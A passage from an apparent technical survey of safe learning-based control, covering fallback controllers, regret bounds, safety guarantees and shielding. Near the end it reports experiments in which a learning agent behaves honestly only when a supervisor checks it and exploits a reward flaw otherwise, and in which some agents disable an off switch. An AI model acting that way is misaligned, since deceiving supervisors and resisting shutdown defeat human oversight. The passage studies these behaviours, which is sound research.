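In the running example, if θ = 1.5 and the learner uses the gain of 0.27, its action differs from the fallback's by 0.73|x|. The fallback therefore takes over when |x| exceeds about 6 at step 100 and about 13 at step 10,000. False alarms are rare when θ = 1 and the learner uses the optimal gain. The difference is then 0.38|x|, which exceeds log 10 with a probability of about 1 in 40 million in the long-run distribution.

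### Why the probing noise shrinks like k^(−1/4)

Without probing, a learner with a fixed gain always applies the same multiple of the state, so it can learn how the system behaves under that gain but cannot estimate A and B separately. The fallback's data in the example had the same limitation when both θ and b were unknown.

By the formula for the extra cost of a takeover, probing with input noise of variance 1/√k adds (1 + P)/√k to the expected cost at step k. For θ = 1 this is 2.618/√k, or about 520 in total over 10,000 steps. The noise gives the learner information in every direction, so the squared estimation error shrinks like 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. The extra cost from an inaccurate gain is quadratic in the gain's error, so estimation errors also add about 1/√k per step.

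If the variance of the probing noise shrinks like k^(β−1), probing adds about T^β to the total regret and estimation errors add about T^(1−β). The larger of the two is smallest at β = 1/2, which gives √T, so other values of β give more regret.

### Three stages of a run

A proof for this kind of learner can easily become circular, because the estimates converge if the states stay moderate, but the states stay moderate only if the estimates are good. The trigger avoids this problem by keeping the applied input, apart from the probing noise, at or below log k even when the estimate is bad. Since the system is also stable on its own, the state stays below a multiple of log(k/δ) at every step with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The gain is limited because a very large gain would make the input almost a copy of the state in some direction, and the data would then contain little information about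 A and B separately.

Lu and Mo divide the run at two random times. From the first, T_stab, onward, one step under the learned gain and one full dwell period under the fallback each reduce the Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀP*x by at least a fixed factor, apart from noise. Here P* solves the Riccati equation of the true system. Since both reduce the same function, any sequence of such steps and dwell periods also reduces it.

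The second time, T_nocb, is the step after which the fallback never takes over again. Between the two times, the system is already stable, and the largest states up to step k are of order √(log k), as expected for k normal draws. The threshold grows like log k, so the states eventually stay below it. After T_nocb, the learner uses only the certainty-equivalent controller, with a small and shrinking error.

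Both times have thin tails:

- P(T_stab ≥ T) is at most of order exp(−c√T) for some c > 0.
- P(T_nocb ≥ T) is at most of order T^(−α) for every α > 0.

The second bound has this form because a normal variable exceeds log k with a probability of about exp(−c(log k)²), which equals k^(−c·log k) and falls faster than any power of k. In the first bound, the proof's estimates seem to give an exponent of c√T/(log T)² instead of c√T, but this doesn't affect the argument that follows.

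### From high probability to almost every run

For a fixed T, Lu and Mo show that with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most a constant times

δ^(−1/4) + √T · (log(T/δ))⁵.

The first term covers the cost incurred up to the last takeover. Setting δ = 1/T² turns this term into √T, so the probability that regret at time T exceeds C√T(log T)⁵ is at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum over all T, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, regret exceeds this bound at only finitely many times and stays within it afterward.

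The tail of T_nocb matters because the first term would become T² if the best available bound on the last takeover were of order 1/δ. The argument also doesn't apply to earlier algorithms that fix δ in advance, because their probability of failure never shrinks.

The logarithms make the bound very loose for any practical run. Even with C = 1, √T(log T)⁵ is below T only after about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps. Simulated results were far better than the bound suggests. Lu and Mo ran the controller on the simplified Tennessee Eastman Process in 10,000 independent trials of 3 × 10⁸ steps each, updating the gain only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. Average regret per step fell roughly like 1/√T in the runs they plotted, and it approached zero even in the worst of the 10,000. The fallback did not take over in any trial after step 1.4 × 10⁶, less than 0.5% of the way through the run. However, doing nothing is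 a safe fallback for this plant, and a plant that needs active stabilization would be a harder test.

### Why the fallback has to stay on for a while

In one dimension, a controller can switch between two stabilizing gains as often as it likes, because each multiplies the state by a number smaller than 1 in size. With more dimensions, switching can itself destabilize the system. Suppose that the state follows one of these matrices, depending on which controller is active:

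| Controller | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5) |
| Learner | (0.5, 2) | (0, 0.5) |

Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either controller alone brings the state to zero. But the learner's controller turns a large second coordinate into a larger first one, and the fallback then turns that first coordinate into a still larger second one. If the two controllers alternate, the state grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

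A threshold prevents unlimited growth, but the state can still cycle forever. Consider a noiseless example in which the fallback acts whenever the state's norm is 10 or more, and the state starts at (0, 9). The learner moves the state to (18, 4.5). Under the fallback, the norm first grows to 39, and it takes six steps to bring it below 10, at (0.3, 6.8). The learner then moves the state to (13.8, 3.4), the fallback takes over again, and the cycle never ends. With a dwell time of 10, the fallback brings the state down to (0.02, 0.7) before the learner resumes control. The norm then rises to about 1.5 before the state decays toward zero.

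Lu and Mo need the dwell time to show that the takeovers stop, but their bound on the state does not depend on it.

A simulation in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) shows a related problem. The system matrix has rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8), a single input acts on the second coordinate, and the fallback applies zero input. Lu and Mo ran a certainty-equivalent learner three ways under the same noise. Without a fallback, the learner picked a destabilizing gain and the state exploded. With a threshold of 10 and a dwell time of 1, the state oscillated around the threshold. With a dwell time of 30, it settled after the fallback took over once. These results come from one representative trial, in which the oscillation involved a destabilizing learned gain, unlike the example above, where both gains were stabilizing. The longer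 dwell time helped by keeping the state small while the estimates improved.

On this system, the logarithmic schedule also starts with dwell times that are too short for the proof. The system's state can double before it shrinks, and the dwell time must be at least 13 steps to reduce the Lyapunov function that defines T_stab. Since the dwell time is log k, rounded down, it reaches 13 only after about 440,000 steps. The controller may settle much sooner in practice, but the proof does not cover those earlier steps. A designer could reach 13 sooner by using a larger multiple of log k, which keeps the growth rate that the theory needs.

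### Cutoffs without a dwell time

Wang and Janson (2020) studied a similar learner before Lu and Mo, in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*. Their learner uses K_0 at any step where the state's norm exceeds C_x·log t or the learned gain's norm exceeds a constant C_K, and returns to the learned gain as soon as both norms are below their cutoffs.

Their theorem gives the leading term of regret exactly, including the constant. With probing noise of variance τ²t^(β−1)(log t)^α, total regret divided by

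(τ²/β) · Tr(BᵀPB + R) · T^β · (log T)^α

converges to 1 in probability, where R is the cost matrix for the inputs. This expression is the cost of the probing noise. Neither K_0 nor the cutoffs appear in it, so the fallback has no effect on the leading term. At β = 1/2 the theorem requires α above 3/2, which makes probing expensive. In the running example with θ = 1, τ = 1 and α = 2, probing would add about 29,000 over the first 10,000 steps, while the optimal controller's total cost is about 16,000.

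Lu and Mo object that without a dwell time, the controller may switch back and forth too often, and that the results therefore hold only when the two closed-loop matrices commute. But Wang and Janson's proof limits the size of the state without requiring the matrices to commute. Over a window of m steps, either K_0 was used at every step and shrank the state, or the state was recently below its cutoff and has since grown by a factor of at most (‖A‖ + ‖B‖C_K)^m. The mean squared state is therefore at most of order (log t)².

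The matrix example supports Lu and Mo on the separate question of whether the takeovers ever stop. The cycle looks the same if the state and the threshold are multiplied by the same number, so a slowly growing threshold does not end it. Noise can knock the state out of the cycle, but this becomes less likely as the threshold grows. Wang and Janson state that takeovers end with probability 1 for any stabilizing K_0, which seems too strong for a pair of controllers like this one.

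Their experiments show how much the details of the fallback affect the early part of a run:

- **Removing the state cutoff.** On a system that is stable without control, a few of 1,000 runs had enormous regret in their first steps. These few raised the mean above the 95th percentile.
- **Changing K_0.** On an unstable system with three state variables, they compared two fallbacks that both gave the closed-loop matrix 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Under the worse one, a disturbance of size 1 in the first coordinate grows to 24 in the third before it fades. Under the better one it never exceeds 0.375 there. With the worse fallback, regret from roughly the first 200 steps dominated the regret from all the remaining steps up to 5,000.
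- **Loosening the gain cutoff.** Raising C_K from 5 to 1,000 on the stable system made little difference at the noise levels that the theory covers.

They also ran posterior sampling on the unstable system, drawing a new sample at every step and using no fallback. Its regret rose steeply at the start as well, even though they had centred the prior on the true system.

### Why an expected bound needs protection against rare runs

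The runs without a state cutoff show why it is harder to bound expected regret than to bound regret with high probability. A typical high-probability theorem bounds regret by C√T·log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't cover the remaining runs, so a bound on expected regret also requires showing that their cost, multiplied by δ, is small.

Shrinking δ does not give square-root regret if the learner has no fallback and can get stuck with a bad gain. With θ = 1.5 and the gain of 0.27, the squared state grows by a factor of 1.52 per step, or about 10¹⁸³ over 1,000 steps. To offset this, δ would have to shrink exponentially in T. The factor log(1/δ) in the regret bound would then grow in proportion to T, making the bound of order T^1.5. With a fallback, the regret from a bad run grows only like a power of T, so setting δ = 1/T² is usually enough and adds only one factor of log T.

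Jedra and Proutiere (2021) describe this conversion in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*. The conversion requires the designer to know T in advance, so they propose an algorithm that does not. Their fallback responds to the sum of all squared states so far rather than to the current state. For a noise level σ² and d state variables, it takes over when the sum exceeds σ²d·t^(1+γ) and hands back control when the sum is below σ²d·t^(1+γ/2), where γ is a positive constant. The gap between the two limits is a form of hysteresis. The fallback also acts when the learned gain is too large or the data are too uninformative in some direction.

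This rule allows much larger states than Lu and Mo's. In the running example, with γ = 1/2, θ = 1.5 and the gain of 0.27, the sum has to exceed one million to trigger the fallback at step 10,000. The state can therefore grow beyond 500 before the fallback takes over, compared with about 13 under Lu and Mo's trigger. Because the sum never falls, the fallback then stays on until the lower limit rises to meet it, which takes more than 50,000 steps.

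Jedra and Proutiere prove that expected regret is at most of order

(d_x + d_u) · √(d_x·T) · log T

plus a constant, where d_x and d_u are the numbers of state variables and inputs. The expected number of steps under the fallback is finite, and the regret from those steps goes into the constant. When B is known and only A is unknown, as in the running example, the bound falls to order log T.

Bayes regret is also an expectation, so it needs the same protection, and Jedra and Proutiere's result can be extended to it. If the prior is confined to a closed and bounded set of systems, and K_0 stabilizes every system in it, the constants in the theorem share an upper bound. Averaging over the prior then gives a Bayes-regret bound of order √T·log T against the true optimum J(Θ). Jedra and Proutiere do not state this corollary, but it gives certainty equivalence a guarantee that Abbasi-Yadkori and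 Szepesvari's theorem could not give posterior sampling with quadratic costs.

An almost-sure bound does not in general imply a bound on the expectation, because regret may eventually stay below a multiple of √T in almost every run even though the time at which this starts has an infinite mean. Lu and Mo's controller avoids this problem. Its inputs never exceed log k plus probing noise, so the root-mean-square total cost is at most T times a power of log T. Runs that still violate the regret bound at time T have a probability of at most 1/T². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they add at most a power of log T to expected regret, which is therefore also of order √T up to logarithms. This bound on expected regret is also an inference from Lu and Mo's bounds.

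The two kinds of regret also differ in how small they can be. Lu and Mo subtract T·J* from the cost of a single run, and this difference fluctuates even under the optimal controller. In the running example with θ = 1, its standard deviation after 10,000 steps is about 265, while √T is 100. No learner can therefore have an almost-sure bound below √T on this regret. The fluctuations cancel in expectation, so a log T bound on expected regret remains possible.

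### Switching between learned gains and between systems

Frequent updates of the learned gain can also make the state blow up, even if the learner never uses the fallback. *Any-Time Regret-Guaranteed Algorithm for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Chekan and Langbort, 2024) studies two remedies. The learner can keep consecutive gains close together, which requires more probing noise, or postpone updates, which works like a dwell time.

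They found that neither remedy works best alone. Keeping all consecutive gains close gives a √t regret bound that grows like ‖P*‖⁸. Partly relaxing this requirement and delaying updates lowers the exponent to 6. For θ = 1.5, P* = 2.63, so this factor shrinks about sevenfold. Dropping the requirement completely makes the bound worse again. They also caution that a shrinking Lyapunov function controls the expected squared state but does not tightly limit individual spikes.

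*Learn and Control while Switching* (Chekan and Langbort, 2022) considers a plant that switches between subsets of its actuators on a schedule. The learner transfers what it has learned about one subset to the next, and the switches must be far enough apart on average to keep the state bounded. For n_s switches, the regret bound is of order √T + n_s√T.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, which they wrote with Etesami, studies a harder version in which the system must pass through a sequence of modes with unknown dynamics. After each switch, the controller learns which mode comes next and decides how long to wait before switching to it. For safety, the expected squared state at each switch must be at most ᾱ times its value at the previous switch, plus a constant, where ᾱ is a chosen number below 1.

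The dwell time that ensures this follows from the Lyapunov function xᵀPx of the active controller, which shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − η per step apart from noise. The controller waits for

(log ρ + log χ − log ᾱ) / (−log(1 − η))

steps, or for one step if this is less than 1. Here ρ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P, and χ is the same ratio for the next mode. The formula can be very cautious. If one treats the two matrices from the switching example as modes, with identity cost matrices and ᾱ = 0.5, it gives 75 steps, although 5 steps are enough to halve the squared state.

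The algorithm uses a mode's learned gain only once it has enough data from that mode. Until then, it uses the mode's fallback for the whole of each visit. The number of visits under the fallback grows only as a power of log n_s. Regret is measured against a controller that has complete information about every mode, uses the optimal gain in each, and computes its waiting times from the same formula as the algorithm. This regret is at most of order |M|^(1/4)·n_s^(3/4) + n_m, up to logarithmic factors, where |M| is the number of modes.

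The last term, n_m, counts the "malignant" switches, those to a mode whose Riccati matrix is not smaller than or equal to the current one. The paper describes the dependence on the total number of switches, n_s, as sublinear, but n_m usually grows in proportion to n_s. If the modes have different Riccati matrices, each non-malignant switch moves to a smaller matrix, so at most |M| − 1 of them can occur in a row. At least about one switch in |M| is therefore malignant, and for a fixed set of modes the whole bound grows linearly with the number of switches.

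### What these learners know in advance

All the algorithms in the table start with a stabilizing gain, the cost matrices and exact measurements of the state. Some need more.

| Work | What triggers the fallback | How long it stays on | Guarantee | Also known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Mo | Proposed input or gain above log k | About log k steps | √T up to logarithms, almost surely | Nothing further |
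| Wang and Janson | State above C_x·log t, or gain above C_K | One step at a time | Exact leading term, in probability | An upper limit on the optimal gain |
| Jedra and Proutiere | Sum of squared states, size of the gain, or poor data | Until the sum is below a lower limit and the other checks pass | √T·log T in expectation | The noise level |
| *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* | Too little data in the current mode | The whole visit to the mode | n_s^(3/4) + n_m, against a dwell-time benchmark | The noise variance and, for each mode, a fallback, a good first estimate, and limits on the dynamics and the optimal cost |

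The fallback adds only a finite amount to expected regret, so Jedra and Proutiere ask whether a learner needs it. Their bound does not settle the question, because the constant depends on how well K_0 controls the system. Wang and Janson's experiment with two fallbacks shows how much regret the fallback can add early on.

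## What does the safety guarantee promise, and what must be known beforehand?

Low regret still leaves room for dangerous states. Jedra and Proutiere's learner can let the state of the running example grow beyond 500 before the fallback takes over, yet its expected regret is of order √T·log T. Whether such a learner counts as safe depends on the guarantee one has in mind, and researchers use the word for at least four:

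| Promise | Meaning | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Limited expected size | At every step t, E[x_t²] is at most a constant | Possible |
| Whole-path probability | With probability at least 1 − ε, the state stays in a set S for all T steps | Possible for finite T if S is large enough |
| Invariance | A state that starts in S never leaves it | Impossible if S is bounded |
| No violations in training | The state meets a stated constraint at every step, while the policy is still changing | Impossible if noise alone can break the constraint |

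To prevent violations during training, designers usually look for an invariant set inside the constraint set (the states that meet the constraint). The state must stay in that invariant set whatever the learner tries, not only under its final policy.

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari assume only that the fallback limits the state's expected size. The state can still leave R and have rare "large spikes". In the example, a state of 5,000 with a probability of one in a million adds only 25 to the expected square. The designer has to verify the assumption for every system in the prior's support. The theorem uses it to bound regret and includes no separate safety guarantee.

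A bound in expectation implies a weak bound on the whole path. With R = [−2, 2], E[x_t²] stays below about 9.5, so by Markov's inequality |x_t| exceeds L with probability at most 9.5/L² at any one step. Adding these probabilities over 10,000 steps guarantees only that the state stays within ±3,080 with probability 99%. Using the noise distribution gives a much tighter bound. With probability 99%, none of 10,000 standard normal disturbances exceeds 4.89 in size, and the state then stays within ±9.8, because inside R the next mean is at most 2.47 for any gain the learner might compute, and outside R the fallback at least halves the state.

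Constraints on expected cost can also limit the probability that a run is ever unsafe, if the threshold is strict enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. Over the T + 1 states of a run, the total is the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the probability that a run contains an unsafe state is at most δ. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the cost constraint. For example, a policy that becomes unsafe in 1% of runs and then stays unsafe for 100 steps meets a 1% limit on probability, but averages one unsafe step per run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter form, in which the total cost of a run must stay below its threshold with probability 1.

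### Gaussian noise and bounded regions

No controller can keep the running example in a bounded region forever. A controller that knows θ can at best cancel θx, which leaves the next state equal to the noise. The noise falls outside [−2, 2] with probability 4.6% at each step, so the chance of staying inside that region for 100 steps is below 1%. A wider region only delays the exit. For [−5, 5], the chance of leaving within a million steps is at least 43%.

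Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, make the same point with a system whose next state is the action plus standard normal noise. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states more generally that unbounded disturbances eventually push a system out of a bounded set with probability 1.

The alternative is to limit the probability of an exit within N steps. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use the rule that a per-step exit probability of at most

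δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N)

keeps the total at or below ε. For ε = 1% and N = 10,000, δ is about one in a million. In the example, no controller can achieve that for a region narrower than ±4.89, which is half the width that the override secures.

Bounds that use less information about the noise can become useless over long runs. A standard bound, based on Ville's inequality, applies to a safety margin h that never exceeds B and keeps at least a fraction α of its value on average at each step. The probability that the system leaves the safe set within K steps is then at most 1 − α^K·h(x_0)/B. If the system starts with the full margin and α = 0.99, this bound reaches 63% after 100 steps. Cosner and colleagues obtain bounds that are often tighter by also limiting the variance of h and how far it can fall below its predicted value.

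Invariance becomes possible if the noise is bounded. When |w_t| ≤ 1, the fallback takes any state in [−2, 2] to one of size at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the interval is invariant under the fallback alone. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that most work on safe control assumes known bounds on disturbances, and says this assumption rarely holds in practice. An engineer who estimates the bound from data may also set it too low, because the data may not include the largest possible disturbance.

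### If the true system lies outside the prior

The running example assumes that θ lies in [0.5, 1.5], but the fallback u = −x stabilizes every θ between 0 and 2. A small error in the assumed range therefore worsens performance but leaves the system stable. If the true θ is 1.6, the posterior concentrates near 1.5, the closest value the prior allows, and the learner settles on a gain of 1.09 instead of the optimal 1.19. Even without takeovers, this adds about 0.057 to the cost per step, or 570 over 10,000 steps. More data cannot correct the error, because Bayes' rule never gives weight to a value the prior excludes.

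A larger error removes the protection. If θ is 2.1, the fallback multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and the learner's gain of 1.09 multiplies it by about 1.01, so neither controller is stable.

Widening only the learner's prior would not help. The learner could then find the best gain for θ = 2.1, which is 1.73 and shrinks the state to 37% of its size at each step. But the fallback would cause a failure by replacing that gain whenever |x| exceeded 2. Noise might end some of these excursions, but each has a chance of never ending, so the state eventually runs away with probability 1.

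The regret theorem does not cover this case, because Bayes regret averages only over systems the prior includes. A monitor could detect the problem quickly, since from x = 20 the next state under the fallback has mean 22, while every θ in the assumed range gives a mean of at most 10. The monitor would still need a different controller to switch to.

### Acting before or after the exit

Suppose the noise never exceeds 1 in size, θ is again in [0.5, 1.5], and the state must stay within ±3. Stabilized Lazy PSRL checks only the current state. With θ = 1.5 and the gain of 0.27, a state of 2 is still in R, so the learner keeps control. The next state can then be as large as 2.47 + 1 = 3.47, which breaks the constraint before the fallback takes over.

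A look-ahead rule executes the learner's proposed action only if the next state would stay within ±3 for every θ in the range and every possible disturbance. One step of look-ahead is enough here because the fallback takes any state within ±3 to one within ±2.5.

Under this rule, the fallback replaces the gain of 0.27 as soon as |x| exceeds 1.62, well before the state reaches the limit. The threshold is 1.62 because 1.23 × 1.62 + 1 is about 3. The gain of 1.09 passes the test everywhere in [−3, 3]. Even in its worst case, θ = 0.5, it takes a state of 3 to one of size at most 2.76. Shrinking R to ±1.62 would also prevent the violation, but the fallback would then override the gain of 1.09 as well whenever |x| exceeds 1.62.

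A rule that checks only the current state needs just a measurement and a threshold, while a look-ahead rule needs a model and reliable limits on the model's errors and on the noise. For most systems, the designer also has to certify the fallback's region of attraction.

### Growing a certified region with data

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a policy that is stable in a small region and enlarge that region as data arrive. They assume that the current state and action determine the next state through a known model plus a smooth unknown error. They use a Gaussian process to learn the error from noisy measurements.

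The method uses a Lyapunov function v that is zero only at the target state. If v falls at every step from every state where v(x) ≤ c, apart from the target, then a system that starts in this level set stays there and converges to the target. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the data and compute confidence intervals for the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, these hold for all states, actions and amounts of data at once.
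2. Turn the intervals into an upper limit on v at the next state.
3. On a grid of states, check that this limit is below v(x) − Lτ. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and L limits how quickly the one-step change in v can vary between states.
4. Choose the policy and the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes.
5. Among the actions whose next state is certain to stay in the level set, try the one with the most uncertain outcome, then add the measurement to the data. The current policy serves as the fallback during this exploration.

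In a noise-free version of the running example with v(x) = |x|, the gain of 0.27 fails the check at first because θ could be 1.5, which would make the state grow by 23% a step. Once the data have ruled out values of θ above 1.1, the state is known to shrink by at least 16% a step. With τ = 0.01, the gain then passes except within about 0.2 of zero, where v falls by less than the margin Lτ. There, the designer has to rely on what is known beforehand about the initial policy.

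The resulting set is invariant with probability 1 − δ. This probability accounts for errors in the model and applies once to the whole run, whereas under noise the probability of leaving the set accumulates with each step. Random disturbances would invalidate the argument because they can raise v from any state near the target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. Their initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown substantially but remained inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. To learn faster, they used narrower confidence intervals that hold for each state separately rather than for all states at once, so the joint guarantee did not cover this experiment. The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, a pendulum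 needs 10,000 points and a robot with 11 state variables needs 10²².

### Certifying states by simulating the fallback

A designer can avoid the grid by checking only the states that the system actually visits. This is the idea behind backup control barrier functions, which Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use in an algorithm called RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield). The designer supplies several backup policies, each with a backup set, a small region that the policy never leaves. At each state, the algorithm does the following:

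1. Simulate each backup policy from the current state for a fixed time.
2. Find the smallest margin by which the simulated path meets the constraint, and the margin by which it ends inside the backup set. The lower of these is the policy's score.
3. Certify the state if at least one policy has a score of zero or more.
4. Execute the action closest to the learner's that keeps the best score from falling too fast. Blend in the backup policy as the score approaches zero, and hand over completely when no margin remains.

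The certified states form an invariant set. If a backup policy can bring the system safely from a state x to its backup set, it can also do so from every later state on that path, and it can then keep the system in the backup set forever. RLBUS checks the path only at sampled times, so it adds a margin for how far the system could move between samples.

Rabiee and Safari mainly add a neural network as another backup policy. Near a backup set, the network blends into the designer's controller, and elsewhere it is trained to raise its score. A badly trained network cannot make the system unsafe, because its simulated paths fail the check and add nothing to the certified set. The certified set grows as the network improves.

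Rabiee and Safari tested this on an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of ±1.5. The angle had to stay within about 2.64 radians of upright and the angular speed within 2. The reward was highest at 0.8 radians, a position that the two designed backup policies could not certify. They compared three ways of training with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Training method | Violations | Outcome |
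|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Several | Unrestricted exploration |
| Two fixed backup policies | None | The best position stayed out of reach |
| RLBUS | None | Higher returns than with fixed backups; after 100 episodes the certified set included the best position |

RLBUS guarantees both invariance and no violations during training, but only if the system's dynamics are known exactly and there is no noise. It learns a policy and a better fallback, but does not need to learn the dynamics. If θ were unknown, a simulation using the wrong value could certify states from which the fallback does not recover.

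### Recovery-based shielding with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines this kind of look-ahead with a model learned during the run. It assumes a linear fallback, a set invariant under that fallback, and disturbances with known bounds. Before each action, the shield predicts the state after the learner's proposed action and after each of N − 1 further steps under the fallback, using an ellipsoid to represent the uncertainty at each step. If every ellipsoid lies in the constraint set and the last lies in the invariant set, the shield allows the learner's action. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

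The guarantee bounds the probability of any safety violation along the whole path. If the check at step t is wrong with probability at most ε_t, this probability is at most the sum of the ε_t. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per step over 200 steps therefore gives at least a 98% probability of staying safe throughout, provided that the Gaussian process is well calibrated.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shielded learner with four other methods on ten tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, it had no violations on any task, and on seven tasks it had or tied for the highest return among the methods without violations. Two of the other methods knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise. The remaining two limited violations only in expectation and sometimes got much higher returns by being unsafe. In a cart-pole task that rewards a target speed, one of these two got a return of 171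 with a safety probability of 0.81, while the shielded learner got 31.

The final policies had no violations, but some occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated.

The theory also has some gaps, which are inferences from the published definitions:

- **The ellipsoids are too small.** Their size comes from a one-dimensional normal distribution. With four state variables and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, each ellipsoid contains about 99.2% of the predicted distribution instead of 99.99%. This is enough for a single flat boundary, but several boundaries checked over N steps have to share the tolerance.
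- **Sensor noise can break invariance.** The fallback must keep the state in its invariant set for every possible measurement error, but the errors are Gaussian and so have no limit. In the running example, a fallback that acts on x + v instead of x passes the error v straight into the next state.
- **The predictions are only roughly Gaussian.** In one obstacle-avoidance task, the predicted distributions failed the paper's own tests of normality at 13 of 21 steps. Small deviations matter more when the tolerance is one in 10,000.

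The stated tolerance is also inconsistent. The paper gives 10⁻⁵ per step for the main experiments, but its printed safety bounds match 10⁻⁴.

The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. Goodall and Belardinelli computed a linear fallback from the simulator's dynamics and set N to 100. The robot never fell and earned 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield overrode the learner at every step. They attribute this to the quality of the fallback and the small size of the set they could verify.

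## Should the learner treat a takeover as part of the world, as a failure or as missing data?

The shield in the Hopper test overrode every action the learner proposed, so all of the learner's data came from the fallback's choices. A learner learns different things from such data depending on how the designer records a takeover. With the overridden kernel p′, takeovers are part of the world, and the learner plans around what the fallback will do. The designer can instead end the episode with a penalty at each takeover, or discard the learner's proposal and store only the action the system received.

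A model-based learner records actions and plans in separate steps. Stabilized Lazy PSRL, for example, estimates Θ from executed actions and then plans for p′. Q-learning and similar methods estimate the value of each action without a model, so the action they store also affects which system they learn to control.

### Three policies for one grid

Suppose a robot has to get from Start to Goal in as few moves as possible:

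| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| free | T (unsafe) | free |
| Start | M (unsafe) | Goal |
| free | wall | free |
| free | free | free |

People sometimes walk through cells M and T, so a fallback takes over there and drives the robot to the nearer of two shelters, left to Start from M or right to the corner from T. The fallback reacts in time on 90% of visits, and on the rest the robot makes its own move. The cost is the number of moves and doesn't include danger.

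Without the fallback, the best route goes straight through M and takes 2 moves. The route over the top, through T, takes 4 moves, and the route around the bottom takes 6.

A learner that treats takeovers as part of the world learns that M usually sends it back to Start, while the fallback in T moves it toward its goal. It therefore takes the top route and relies on the fallback on most trips.

If each takeover now ends the episode at a cost of 10, the route through M costs 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1 on average and the top route costs 11.2, so the learner goes around the bottom.

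Finally, suppose a Q-learner stores only executed actions. Its data show that moving right from M reaches the goal, and that the robot often moved left from M instead. The data don't record that the fallback chose the left moves. The learner therefore learns that M is one move from the goal and heads for M every time. Each attempt takes two moves, and only one in ten succeeds.

| Treatment of takeovers | Route | Average moves with the fallback | Takeovers per trip | Moves without the fallback |
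|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the world | Top | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Failure | Bottom | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Only executed actions stored | Through M | 20 | 9 | 2 |

If the fallback always reacts in time, the data are missing. The robot never moves right from M, so the learner's cost estimate for that move stays at its initial value. If all estimates start at 0, the move appears to cost nothing, and the robot shuttles between Start and M until it happens to explore something else. If they start at 10, it learns the top route. Oh describes similar "chattering" in policies that keep triggering a safety filter.

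### What the stored action does to a value estimate

If the learner stores the action it proposed with the reward that followed, it estimates the value of *proposing* that action, including the fallback's response, which is the value in p′. If it stores the executed action instead, it estimates the value of *carrying out* that action, and it goes wrong only when it assumes that the system will carry out its next choice.

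Langlois and Everitt show that this assumption differs between algorithms that all store executed actions. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. Sarsa, a related method, values it by the next action, and has two versions for when actions can be overridden. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring the override. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system executed next, so its values account for later takeovers but not for one at the current step. In the grid, it would learn to avoid M and take the top route.

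They tested these algorithms on a task in which an agent chooses between a simulation and the real world, then completes a job honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives a reward of −3. The agent has a 10% chance of landing in the setting it didn't choose. The averages below follow from these rules.

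| Algorithm | Learned behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality and exploit there, but behave honestly in the simulation | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call the lowest-scoring agents arguably the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

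Ignoring an override is not always desirable. In two further tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer who wants the good behavior in both cases can store executed actions for the off switch and proposed actions for the whisky, so that the learner treats drunkenness as part of the world. This requires the modification to depend only on the current state and the policy's choice there, which rules out the supervisor who checks behavior in another state.

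A fallback that protects a plant is more like the whisky example than the off-switch example, because the designer wants the learner to predict what will happen outside R. Ignoring takeovers is easier to justify when a human supervisor intervenes and the learner might find ways to prevent the takeovers.

### Ending the episode with a penalty

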